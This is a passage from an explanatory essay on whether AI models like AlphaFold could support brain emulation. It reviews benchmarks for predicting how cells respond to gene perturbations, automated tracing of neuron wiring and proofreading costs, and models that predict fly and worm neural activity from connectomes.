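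In the data for their first experiment, biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together, in cells from a leukaemia. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The team compared them with a baseline that just adds up the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = (result for A) + (result for B) − (untreated cells)

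Gene activity is given on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's value is 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is turned up and 6 when B is, the baseline predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 when both are. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

The sum ignores interactions between the two genes, which biologists would most like a model to find. The full data contained 5,035 such interactions. The deep models were no better at detecting them than a baseline that always predicts no change, and so flags an interaction wherever the sum predicts an effect. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

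The team then tested genes that the models had never seen anyone change. Here the simplest baseline was the average response to all the other changes. They also fitted a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of measured responses, with a row for each gene measured and a column for each gene changed. G and P describe each measured gene and each changed gene with a few numbers, W holds the fitted weights that connect them, and b is the average. No deep model consistently beat either the average or the linear model. The only method that consistently beat all the others was the linear model with P taken from the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. Training on data about the effects of changing genes helped more than training on large atlases of undisturbed cells, which helped only slightly.

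Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines and mostly from cancers, but they asked the developers of the models to check their code. The harder objection is about how to score predictions. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a model can score well by predicting that almost nothing happens. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. Correlations between predicted and measured gene activity were above 0.95 on most datasets, which made the methods look almost equally excellent. Scores based on the change from untreated cells separated them better. One deep model, PerturbNet, was the best at identifying which genes would respond, but no method worked reliably on new cell types.

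*AmbiModBench* (2026) cites a 2025 reply to the sceptics whose title claims that deep models do beat uninformative baselines on "well-calibrated metrics". *VCBench* (2026) accepts that scores focused on the specific effects of a change can reveal advantages of deep learning. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says the question is unsettled. But *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) again found that a trivial linear baseline beat the paper's own deep models, and *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that beats several well-known deep ones on unseen cell lines.

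The field does have a blind test. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, aiming for something like CASP. The institute measured about 300,000 stem cells, each with one of 300 genes turned down, and kept some of the results secret. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models didn't yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. On the simplest measure, the average error per gene, almost all of them did worse than the baseline. The winners said they had fed simple statistics into their network because AI alone wasn't reliably better.

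Some entrants also found that they could raise their scores without making better predictions, for example by exaggerating the size of every effect. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that random data treated with such tricks sometimes outscored the best models. A blind test only works if the score measures what people care about, and biologists haven't agreed on such a score for cells.

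For 2026, the organisers combined six measures and set a harder task. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) asked for predictions in six cell lines for which entrants had data only from undisturbed cells. The winner, the DNA sequencer maker Illumina, trained its model on its own atlas of gene-editing experiments, which is planned to cover at least 200 cell lines. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

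The most encouraging result for deep learning came in December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cells and had it predict how the response to each perturbation would differ from the average response. By their measure, it recovered 49% of the recoverable signal, against 33% for the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar scope. The developers made this comparison themselves, not through a blind contest. They also tested some of the model's suggestions in the laboratory, where several compounds made thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to kill, though the effect varied between cell lines. If the result holds up, deep learning has started to beat the baselines, though it still misses about half of the recoverable signal.

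Modelling cells is much harder than predicting how proteins fold, partly because of the data. Cellular Intelligence, a biotech company, reports a study in which measurement noise limited models of cells much more than models of protein sequences. Many current techniques miss over half of the RNA in a cell. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, thinks an accurate model of the cell needs "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (Biohub, 2026) describes the $1.8 billion that Biohub and its partners announced in October to produce such data. Datasets also cover different genes, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to leave one model out of their second experiment because most of the genes it required were missing.

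More data of the same kind might not be enough. The same genetic change can have different effects in different cells, so a model needs information about the cell as well as the gene's name, and nobody knows how much. These experiments also destroy each cell to count its RNA, so no one can measure the same cell before and after the change, and a model has to learn from comparisons between groups of cells. AlphaFold uses alignments of the thousands of working versions of a protein that evolution left, but there is no comparable record of what happens when someone switches off a gene in a kidney cell.

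### Could a brain be grown from molecules upwards?

The most literal way to apply AlphaFold to brain emulation would be to skip the scan. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, an online essay whose author calls it very speculative and claims no expertise, proposes simulating a brain's development from the start. Chemistry simulations would yield models of proteins, which would be used to simulate organelles (the working parts of a cell), then whole cells, and finally a growing brain. At each level, researchers would adjust the simulation until it matched experiments, train a neural network to imitate it with less computation, and build the next level out of copies of that network.

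The essay makes two reasonable points in favour of simulating development. First, an emulated person has to be able to learn, so any emulation needs to model how neurons change and form connections, and simulating development may not be much harder. Second, copies of the same part share the same parameters. A brain's billions of neurons all share one genome of about 750 megabytes, so a simulation of development may have far fewer unknown parameters than a model that fits each neuron separately.

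It can still be very hard to work out what a short set of instructions will produce. A protein's sequence is only a few hundred letters long, yet researchers took fifty years to learn to predict its shape. AlphaFold is also a strange precedent for working upwards from chemistry, because it didn't simulate folding and relied on evolutionary and laboratory data that aren't available for the higher levels of this plan.

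The cell results are the best available test of the middle of the ladder, and they are discouraging. Current models struggle to predict one kind of measurement after one intervention in cells that laboratories grow by the million. A developing neuron has to divide, migrate, grow branches, connect to particular cells and respond to its neighbours over months or years. Small errors would accumulate in a simulation of that process. If a model gets each of 500 successive steps right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it gets through all of them less than 1% of the time. Real embryos correct many of their mistakes, but a model would do the same only if it got the correcting mechanisms right.

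It isn't even clear that knowledge from one level helps at the next one up. In *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) treat this as the decisive question for virtual cells. They ask whether a model that must obey known biochemical rules predicts new experiments better than an otherwise identical model without them. The scanless plan assumes that lower-level knowledge does help, and at several levels. GenBio AI, a company that David Baker co-founded, has released a preview of a system that it says simulates a human cell from DNA to whole-cell behaviour. It covers two cell lines, one from a leukaemia and one from a liver cancer, and Baker says that cell biology isn't solved.

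The essay suggests practising on roundworms first and says that people have already simulated them. Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025), however, calls worm simulation an open problem and attributes this to a lack of data. The essay's author doesn't expect the plan to succeed before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is built, unless the race to build it stops for a long time.

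Even a perfect model of brain development would produce a plausible human brain, but not a particular person's, because chance and experience both affect which neurons connect. Researchers would have no original to compare it with neuron by neuron, so they could only check whether it resembled human brains in general. A scan records the wiring of a specific brain, which gives researchers an original to copy and means they don't have to predict how it developed.

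## Can specialised models trace a brain's wiring?

Tracing is the stage of brain emulation most like protein structure prediction. It has a right answer, because each point in the tissue was part of either a particular cell or the narrow gaps between cells.

Tracing a brain's wiring easily meets several of the conditions AlphaFold depended on. The search space is enormous. If a block of tissue has 300 places where two fragments might join, there are 2^300, or about 10^90, ways to accept or reject those joins. The objective is clear, since researchers can count the mistakes. The domain is also restricted, because neurons branch like trees and don't loop back to join themselves, and a model can learn such regularities.

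Tracing is difficult mainly because brain tissue has almost no empty space. A one-megapixel electron-microscope image may show hundreds of separate objects with less than 10% background, according to *Cross-Classification Clustering* (2018). An axon, the thin fibre that carries a neuron's signals away, may run through many thousands of slices, packed among fibres that look much the same.

### How a flood-filling network traces one neuron

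Older programs worked in two steps. A neural network marked likely boundaries between cells, and a separate procedure then filled in the regions between the boundaries. The network's training did not take account of how the second step would use those boundaries. In *Flood-Filling Networks*, Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016) replaced both steps with a single network that traces one neuron at a time. They tested it on zebra finch brain images whose voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measured 10 by 10 by 20 nanometres.

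1. The program picks a starting point, or seed, as far as possible from anything that looks like a cell boundary.
2. The network receives a block of the image around the seed, 33 by 33 by 17 voxels, which is about a third of a micrometre on each side. It also receives a mask of the same size, which holds the current estimate of the probability that each voxel belongs to the neuron. At the start, the mask is 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else.
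3. The network outputs an improved mask, and the program copies it onto a canvas that covers the whole volume.
4. The program checks the mask about 80 nanometres from the centre in each of six directions. Wherever it finds a probability of at least 0.9, it adds that location to a queue.
5. The program moves to the next location in the queue and runs the network again, with the part of the mask that it has already filled in.
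6. When the queue is empty, the trace is finished, and the program starts another one from a new seed.

Several neurons may pass through the same block, and the mask specifies which one to follow.

To train the network, people labelled every neuron in 33 small blocks of tissue. The training software then adjusted the network to reduce this error, added up over all the voxels in a block:

loss = −Σ [m log v + (1 − m) log(1 − v)]

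Here v is the network's probability for a voxel and m is the target, which is 0.95 inside the neuron and 0.05 outside it. A voxel inside the neuron adds about 0.2 to the loss if the network outputs 0.95 and about 2.8 if it outputs 0.05, so the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

When the trained network runs on new images, the program also prevents a voxel's probability from rising again once it has dropped below 0.5. This rule makes a trace more likely to stop too early than to spill into a neighbouring cell, so many neurons come out in fragments.

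The next step is to join the fragments. A 2018 version of the method uses the same network for this, according to *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019). The program places a seed in each of two fragments, close to where they meet, and checks whether the trace from each seed fills the other fragment.

### Why long axons are hard

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different neurons. Merges take much more work to repair, so Januszewski and colleagues chose a score that penalises them heavily by counting every stretch of neuron inside a merged object as wrong. *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* points out that a single error can lose an entire branch or attach it to the wrong cell.

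A common measure of tracing quality is the expected run length. Pick a random point on a real neuron and measure the length of the correctly traced fragment that contains it. The expected run length is the average over all such points:

expected run length = (l₁² + l₂² + …)/L

Each l is the length of a correct fragment, and L is the total length of all the neurons. Any fragment that contains a merge counts as zero. If the software breaks a 10 mm axon in the middle, the result is (25 + 25)/10 = 5 mm. If the break is 1 mm from the end, the result is (81 + 1)/10 = 8.2 mm, because most of the axon is still in one piece.

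Suppose that a program makes one error per 5 mm of axon on average, and that the errors are independent. An axon with 50 mm of branches will have ten errors on average, and the chance that it has none is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. So a program can be right almost everywhere and still get nearly every long axon wrong. To trace 90% of such axons without error, it could make only one error per 475 mm on average.

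### What the corrections cost

People fix these errors by hand, rotating the traced shapes on a screen and checking them against the images. Even so, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that the map the FlyWire consortium published in 2024 took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes for each of the brain's 139,255 neurons. Schons gives a similar figure of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but says that a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

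In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published a study of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Its summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, names proofreading as the most time-consuming and expensive step, requiring about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons reports the study's cost estimates as $7–21 billion for proofreading and $200–300 million for imaging. Proofreading 70 million neurons would therefore cost $100–300 per neuron.

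These estimates don't fit together well. Schons also says that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. His 40 hours per neuron is more than ten times the roughly three hours that 100,000 person-years would allow. The larger figures may describe neurons that people corrected very thoroughly, but nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain, so all of these estimates are guesses about how hard it would be.

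E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that is developing an alternative, puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost. But its own breakdown of Wellcome's estimate includes $1.1 billion for imaging and segmentation, which would make proofreading between 86% and 95% of the total, still by far the largest item. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) add that the cost of manual work limits researchers who want to map and compare several related brains.

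### Joining fragments by their shape

A flood-filling network works on one tiny block at a time, whereas a human proofreader can zoom out and see that a proposed neuron has an axon growing out of the side of another axon, which is probably a mistake. In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system that automates some of this judgement.

*MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how PATHFINDER works. The system starts with neurons that flood-filling networks have left in many small fragments, and identifies pairs of fragments that might belong together. A second network, called SHAPE, scores whether the joined pair looks like part of a real neuron. Its input is the fibre within 10 micrometres of a central point, represented as 8,192 points on the fibre's surface. PATHFINDER then searches for the combination of joins that gives the most plausible neurons.

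SHAPE learned from 1,795 mouse axons that people had already proofread. Its developers used pieces of these axons as examples of plausible shapes, and joined pieces of two different axons to make implausible ones.

PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes about a tenth as many axon errors as the previous best method and lets people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in a given time. Its error rate is still high. Rieger and colleagues count 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon, so an axon with 50 mm of branches would have about 40.

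The 84-fold figure compares PATHFINDER with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, so it depends on which estimate is used. Rieger and colleagues divide 300,000 person-years, which they give as the lower end of Wellcome's range, by 84 to get about 3,600. Schons says that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. The close match suggests that Schons's figure is the speed of people correcting PATHFINDER's output. That speed would be a 27-fold improvement on the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's summary.

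Either way, the remaining work is about a hundred times what the fly brain needed, and even this may be optimistic. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of neural wiring, so at PATHFINDER's error rate a whole brain would have more than a billion errors. With 3,700 person-years, proofreaders would have about 20 seconds for each one, so most errors would have to be very quick to fix or unimportant enough to leave.

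A shortage of proofread neurons limits how well SHAPE can learn. Rieger and colleagues tried to get around this with MoGen, a model that generates artificial pieces of neuron. They produced 126 million examples of wrongly joined axons and used them for 10% of SHAPE's implausible examples. This cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre, which they estimate would save up to 157 person-years on a mouse brain.

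More artificial data didn't help. SHAPE did slightly worse when half of the implausible examples were artificial than when none were, and much worse when all of them were. AlphaFold 2 could rely much more heavily on its own predictions because they were made from the sequences of real proteins that the network had not yet trained on, which added new information about nature. MoGen could only produce variations on the axons that people had already traced.

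### Language models as proofreaders

A language model that can read images might proofread without any special training. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ConnectomeBench*, using data from the fly brain and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Both mapping projects had saved every human correction, so the team could turn the corrections into questions with known answers. They showed the models each fragment from the top, side and front, and asked whether two fragments belonged together or whether one contained a merge error.

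The best language model on these tasks was OpenAI's o4-mini. The table compares it with a small image-recognition network that the team trained for each task, and with students trained in proofreading. Each entry gives the percentage of correct answers for the fly, then the mouse.

| Task | o4-mini | Small trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should these two fragments join? | 75 / 79 | 72 / 67 | 84 / 90 |
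| Which of two candidates should join, if either? | 83 / 85 | 72 / 69 | 90 / 92 |
| Does this fragment contain a merge? | 63 / 62 | 77 / 80 | 74 / 80 |
| Which of two fragments contains a merge, if either? | 74 / 70 | 57 / 54 | 84 / 80 |

The language model did better than the trained network at repairing splits, but it was not much better than chance at detecting whether a single fragment contained a merge. The small network did about as well as people on that task.

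Brown and colleagues also read o4-mini's written reasoning and found some mistaken assumptions. For example, it rejected joins across large gaps, although missing slices often leave gaps in the images. The team added seven rules of thumb to the instructions to correct such mistakes, and accuracy on the first task rose from 68% to 79% for the mouse. Being able to correct mistakes through written instructions is an advantage over a specialised network, which usually needs new training examples.

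The samples were small, with about 100 questions per task for the models and 50 for the people, so differences of a few points mean little. The newest models tested came out in spring 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Any proofreader that works alone on a whole brain must be far more accurate than the people in this test. A 90% success rate over a billion decisions would leave 100 million mistakes. A language model also isn't a narrow AI in the sense used here, which matters to anyone who prefers narrow tools for safety.

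### Making neurons easier to tell apart

Besides improving the software, researchers can reduce errors by labelling neurons before imaging them. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes. Coloured antibodies then make the proteins visible under a light microscope. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if they are far apart.

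The number of possible barcodes doubles with each added protein. With 20 proteins, each equally likely to be present or absent, there are 2^20 combinations, so any two neurons would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a barcode. Real barcodes would distinguish neurons less reliably, because some proteins would be more common than others and the microscope would misread some. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus traced labelled neurons more accurately. The method hasn't yet produced a connectome of a whole brain.

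Barcodes can help where more training can't, because a stack of greyscale images, unlike most protein sequences, doesn't always contain enough information to determine the answer. If several slices are missing and two similar fibres continue beyond the gap, the images may not show which is which, but a barcode could.

Barcodes could also provide a check that doesn't rely on human judgement. Researchers now score tracing programs against people's corrections, so a program that made the same mistakes as its proofreaders would get a perfect score. X-ray crystallography gave protein researchers an independent measurement, and barcodes might do the same for tracing.

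Light microscopes normally can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow thin axons. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue by soaking it in a polymer that swells. Schons says researchers can now enlarge a brain to 20 times its normal size, which brings the limit down to about 10 nanometres of original tissue, similar to the pixel size in electron microscopy. In a May 2025 *Nature* paper, Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues described LICONN, a method that uses light microscopy to reconstruct the connections in mammalian brain tissue.

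Some researchers trace a small number of glowing neurons instead of every neuron in a block. *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* (2026) describes a program that follows such neurons across a mouse brain. It loads high-resolution images only along each neuron's path, so it can process a petabyte-scale dataset with a single graphics processor. The resulting traces show where individual neurons go, which is useful for checking long axons, but they don't provide a full list of connections.

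### Do good scores carry over to new tissue?

The best-known contest for tracing software, SNEMI3D, began in 2013 and uses a small block of mouse cortex. One of its two scores, the Rand error, is based on whether the program and the human labels agree about which pairs of voxels belong to the same neuron. In 2017 Kisuk Lee and colleagues reported "superhuman accuracy" on this benchmark. Yet the fly brain map still needed 33 person-years of corrections, and *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) reports that large connectomes still need proofreading after automatic segmentation.

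One reason is that a small block contains only short pieces of axon. A program can trace each piece correctly and still make a dozen errors following an axon across the brain. SNEMI3D has also used the same tissue since it started, whereas CASP gives its entrants new proteins in every round. A laboratory could easily set up a fresh test by imaging new tissue and inviting entrants to trace it with their programs before anyone proofreads it. Scoring the test would be expensive, though, because it would require a lot of human proofreading.

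There is little evidence on how well PATHFINDER would perform on other datasets. The axons its developers held back from training came from the same block of mouse cortex as the training data, with the same staining and the same microscope. The 84-fold estimate for a whole mouse brain assumes that the rest of the brain is about as easy to trace as this sample.

Differences between species are a problem too. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) say in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that neurons have distinct shapes in different species, so the team trained separate versions of MoGen for the zebra finch and the fruit fly. In ConnectomeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified the kind of object it was shown 82% of the time for the mouse but only 46% for the fly, averaged over the categories. Brown and colleagues also tried NEURD, which applies hand-written rules to the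 shapes of neurons. It only works on fragments that contain a cell body, so only 14 of their merge examples were suitable, and it didn't correctly identify the error in any of them.

The general methods transfer to new datasets better than the trained networks do. Google's researchers first demonstrated flood-filling networks on zebra finch brain tissue and later used the method on mouse cortex. But a network trained on one set of images may do badly on another with different staining or thicker slices. Connectomics also has no common standard like the Protein Data Bank's.

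This problem should get smaller as researchers finish more maps. Every correction a proofreader makes is also a training example, and the fly and mouse projects have saved these corrections. The first brain of a new species, or the first imaged with a new kind of microscope, will probably still need a lot of manual work, but later ones should need less.

### Interpreting a measurement or replacing it

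Even a perfect tracing program, one that worked on any tissue and needed no proofreading, would be less useful to brain emulation than AlphaFold is to structural biology. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure without anyone measuring it, but a tracing program can only interpret images of tissue that someone has already taken.

AlphaFold starts from a sequence that is usually already in a database, and its prediction often saves a biologist from measuring the structure. A tracing program needs a complete set of images of the brain, and someone has to make a new set for each brain. For the recent map of a male fly's nervous system, researchers cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Wellcome's plan for the mouse would need 20 microscopes for about five years.

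So the cost of mapping another brain can't fall to almost nothing, as the cost of predicting another protein structure did. Schons estimates that if proofreading were almost fully automated, the first mouse connectome would cost a few hundred million dollars and each later one tens of millions. These costs are far below Wellcome's estimate but still far too high for most laboratories.

To replace the scan, a model would have to predict a brain's wiring from something much easier to measure, such as its genome. Like the scanless plan, this approach could at best produce a typical brain, not a particular animal's.

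AI has replaced a smaller measurement in this field, the test for which chemical each synapse in the fly brain releases. It can identify the chemical only because the images contain visible clues to it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that electron microscopy captures very little about the types of receptor at a synapse or the ion channels in a cell, both of which affect how a neuron responds to its inputs. Even a perfect tracing program would leave those properties unknown, so a modeller would have to measure them another way or infer them from the neurons' activity.

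## Can a model predict what neurons do from how they are wired?

A connectome is to a brain roughly what an amino acid sequence is to a protein. Each lists which parts connect to which, without showing what the whole will do. An AlphaFold for brains would take a connectome and a stimulus and predict which neurons fire, when, and how strongly.

Emulating a large brain probably depends on a model that can predict what neurons do from how they are wired. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping ever larger brains will become feasible, but that recordings will cover only a limited share of their individual cells for the foreseeable future. Researchers will have to infer what the other cells do from their structure.

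### What a connectome leaves out

Many models of neural circuits use an equation like this one:

τ dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + input

Here x is a list of every neuron's activity, which decays towards zero if nothing drives it. The time constant τ sets how quickly a neuron responds. W is a table of connection strengths with a row and a column for each neuron, where positive numbers represent excitatory connections and negative numbers represent inhibitory ones. The function φ converts a neuron's activity into the signal it sends to others, and is usually zero until the activity passes a threshold. The last term is the input from the senses.

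For the 139,255 neurons of the FlyWire map, W has about 19 billion entries. The map has only about 50 million synapses, so more than 99.7% of those entries must be zero. A connectome therefore removes most of the unknowns. It also gives the number of synapses behind each remaining entry, and it often provides enough evidence to predict whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

A wiring map doesn't give the connection strengths, time constants or thresholds. Modellers usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, although the review *Connectomes* says the relationship probably isn't that simple. Neuromodulators can strengthen or weaken many connections at once, and learning changes them too, but a map shows one moment in one animal. Fly maps also lack electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from cell to cell. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics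 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that anyone who leaves these out will miss many parallel pathways.

Two circuits can have the same connectome and do different jobs. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other and each receives a constant input of 3. A map shows ten synapses in each direction but not how strong the connections are. Let φ pass on positive activity unchanged and block negative activity. If each inhibitory connection has a strength of 0.5, both neurons settle at 2, because 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the strength is 2, whichever neuron starts slightly ahead rises to 3 and pushes the other down to 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, which silences it. The circuit then acts as a switch that stores which neuron was ahead.

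### Training a fly's visual system to see motion

One way to find the missing numbers is to look for values that let the circuit do its job. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried this on the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. It consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. The team pieced together the wiring of a typical column from several partial maps and repeated it 721 times, which gave a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections.

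The neurons belong to 64 types, and the team assumed that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. They also assumed that every synapse from one given type to another has the same strength, so ten synapses count twice as much as five. These assumptions left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

The team then played video clips to the model's photoreceptors and trained the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small extra network, the decoder, converted the neurons' activity into that estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, and the decoder received the activity from only one, so the fly network had to make the comparison itself. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

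The team trained 50 such models from different starting points, took the ten that did the task best, and compared them with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some cells in the visual system respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Biologists had established the preference of 32 of the cell types in the model, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The best model got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that the cells known as T4 and T5 detect motion in particular directions and that the cells feeding into them don't.

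The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A network with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well, which was the easier task, but it predicted the direction of motion badly. A trained network that was given only which cell types connect to which, without the cell-by-cell detail, predicted activity poorly. The full method therefore needed both the detailed wiring and the training.

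The 50 models reached different solutions. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. The simulated T4c cells preferred upward motion in some models, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for models whose cells preferred upward motion and 5.316 for those whose cells preferred downward motion, a difference of less than half a percent. Models that performed better did tend to have more realistic cells (the correlation was 0.60), but the differences in error were so small that performance on the task is weak evidence of which solution the fly uses.

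*FlyHack* (2026) examines how much conclusions about mechanisms in this model depend on which trained version a researcher studies. It also compares the model with other kinds of network, but cautions that these differ from it in much more than wiring, including training schedule and time constants. If the fly model does better, the wiring may not be the reason.

This approach depends on knowing what the circuit does. Decades of experiments had shown that these cells compute motion, so the team could turn that into a task with a score. The functions of most brain circuits aren't known well enough to do this.

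### Running the whole fly brain without training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did not train their model, which they describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It covers 127,400 neurons and is the model behind the brain in Eon's video. Almost all of the values that its neurons share come from earlier studies. The team had to choose only how much a single synapse changes the next neuron's voltage, which they set at 0.275 millivolts.

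To use the model, a researcher switches on sensory neurons and sees which others fire. The team concentrated on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis (its feeding tube), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of the proboscis. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one simulation out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

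The broadest test covered 106 types of neuron. The team used light to switch on each type in living flies, a method called optogenetics, and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it ruled out, four also lifted it. The model was right about 95% of the types, but always answering "no" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types lifted the proboscis. A more informative measure is that the model found 10 of those 14 with one false positive. When the team made the simulated neurons fire faster, the model produced five more false positives.

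Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the 106 from the screen, 84% agreed. Some predictions contradicted what biologists had expected. For example, taste neurons called Ir94e had seemed to make low levels of salt attractive, but they suppressed feeding both in the model and in real flies. The model also correctly predicted that bitter taste would suppress the response to very strong sugar but that the Ir94e neurons would not.

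Two of the model's failures have likely explanations. It did not predict that a cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits other neurons, and the team suspects that it silences a second inhibitory neuron that normally holds back the cells that drive feeding. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed the importance of a type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

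The successes are mostly yes-or-no answers about short pathways from a sense to a movement. The team doubts that the predicted firing rates are accurate, and expects the model to do badly where constant inhibition or neuromodulation is important. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) has since extended the approach from the brain to the nerve cord.

Wiring is less reliable for predicting the details of what a cell does. The Transmitter describes recordings that Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford made from many cell types in the fly's visual system. The recordings showed no relationship between a neuron's size and how much of the visual field it responds to, though models tend to assume that larger neurons respond to larger areas. Cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike either. Clandinin compares connectome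 models to a pointillist painting, which shows a scene from a distance but shouldn't be read dot by dot.

### The worm's measured signals

The worm *C. elegans* allows a stricter test because its wiring is the best mapped of any animal's and its nervous system is small enough to study almost cell by cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron for a fraction of a second, and watched the others for the next 30 seconds. They repeated this in 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

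A signal travelled from one neuron to the other in 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, by a strict statistical standard. Signals were more likely to pass between directly connected neurons, but many such pairs showed no detectable signal, and some neurons responded strongly to others they were barely connected to.

A direct comparison with the map would be unfair, because a signal can also take an indirect route through several neurons. So the team built a simulation that included all the routes, taking connection strengths from the connectome and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Measured responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones. But the R² between predicted and measured sizes was negative, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

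The poor agreement might have come from wrong connection strengths rather than wrong wiring. To check this, the team used software to find the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the map. Agreement improved but was still poor. No choice of values for the non-zero entries of W in the equation above could match the measurements well, at least under the team's simplifying assumptions.

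Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides and other molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release, neurons' responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet several distant neurons responded strongly when Randi and colleagues activated it. In the mutants, those neurons responded much less or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these released molecules, some in less than a second.

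These results may not generalise. The engineered worms were sluggish even when free to move, so their signals may not be normal. The simulation's timing assumptions could also be wrong. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting molecules may work better in a worm's tiny head than across a mammal's brain. But mammals have neuropeptides too, and the fly model's failure with Usnea probably has the same cause.

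The worm and fly results are compatible because the worm test was harder. The fly teams mostly asked whether a neuron responds at all, or which of two stimuli it prefers, in circuits that biologists already understood well. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly most of the neurons in the worm's head affect one another, which an emulation would have to predict.

More recent worm studies use the atlas as a reference. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* sorted neurons into groups using a simulation of the wiring. These groups differed from those found in the measured signals, although the two sets of neurons being compared weren't exactly the same.

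### When different models fit the same data

If the wiring isn't enough, researchers can record some of the neurons and adjust the model's parameters until it matches the recordings. This can fail, even with only two neurons, because many sets of parameters may fit the available data equally well, a problem called lack of identifiability.

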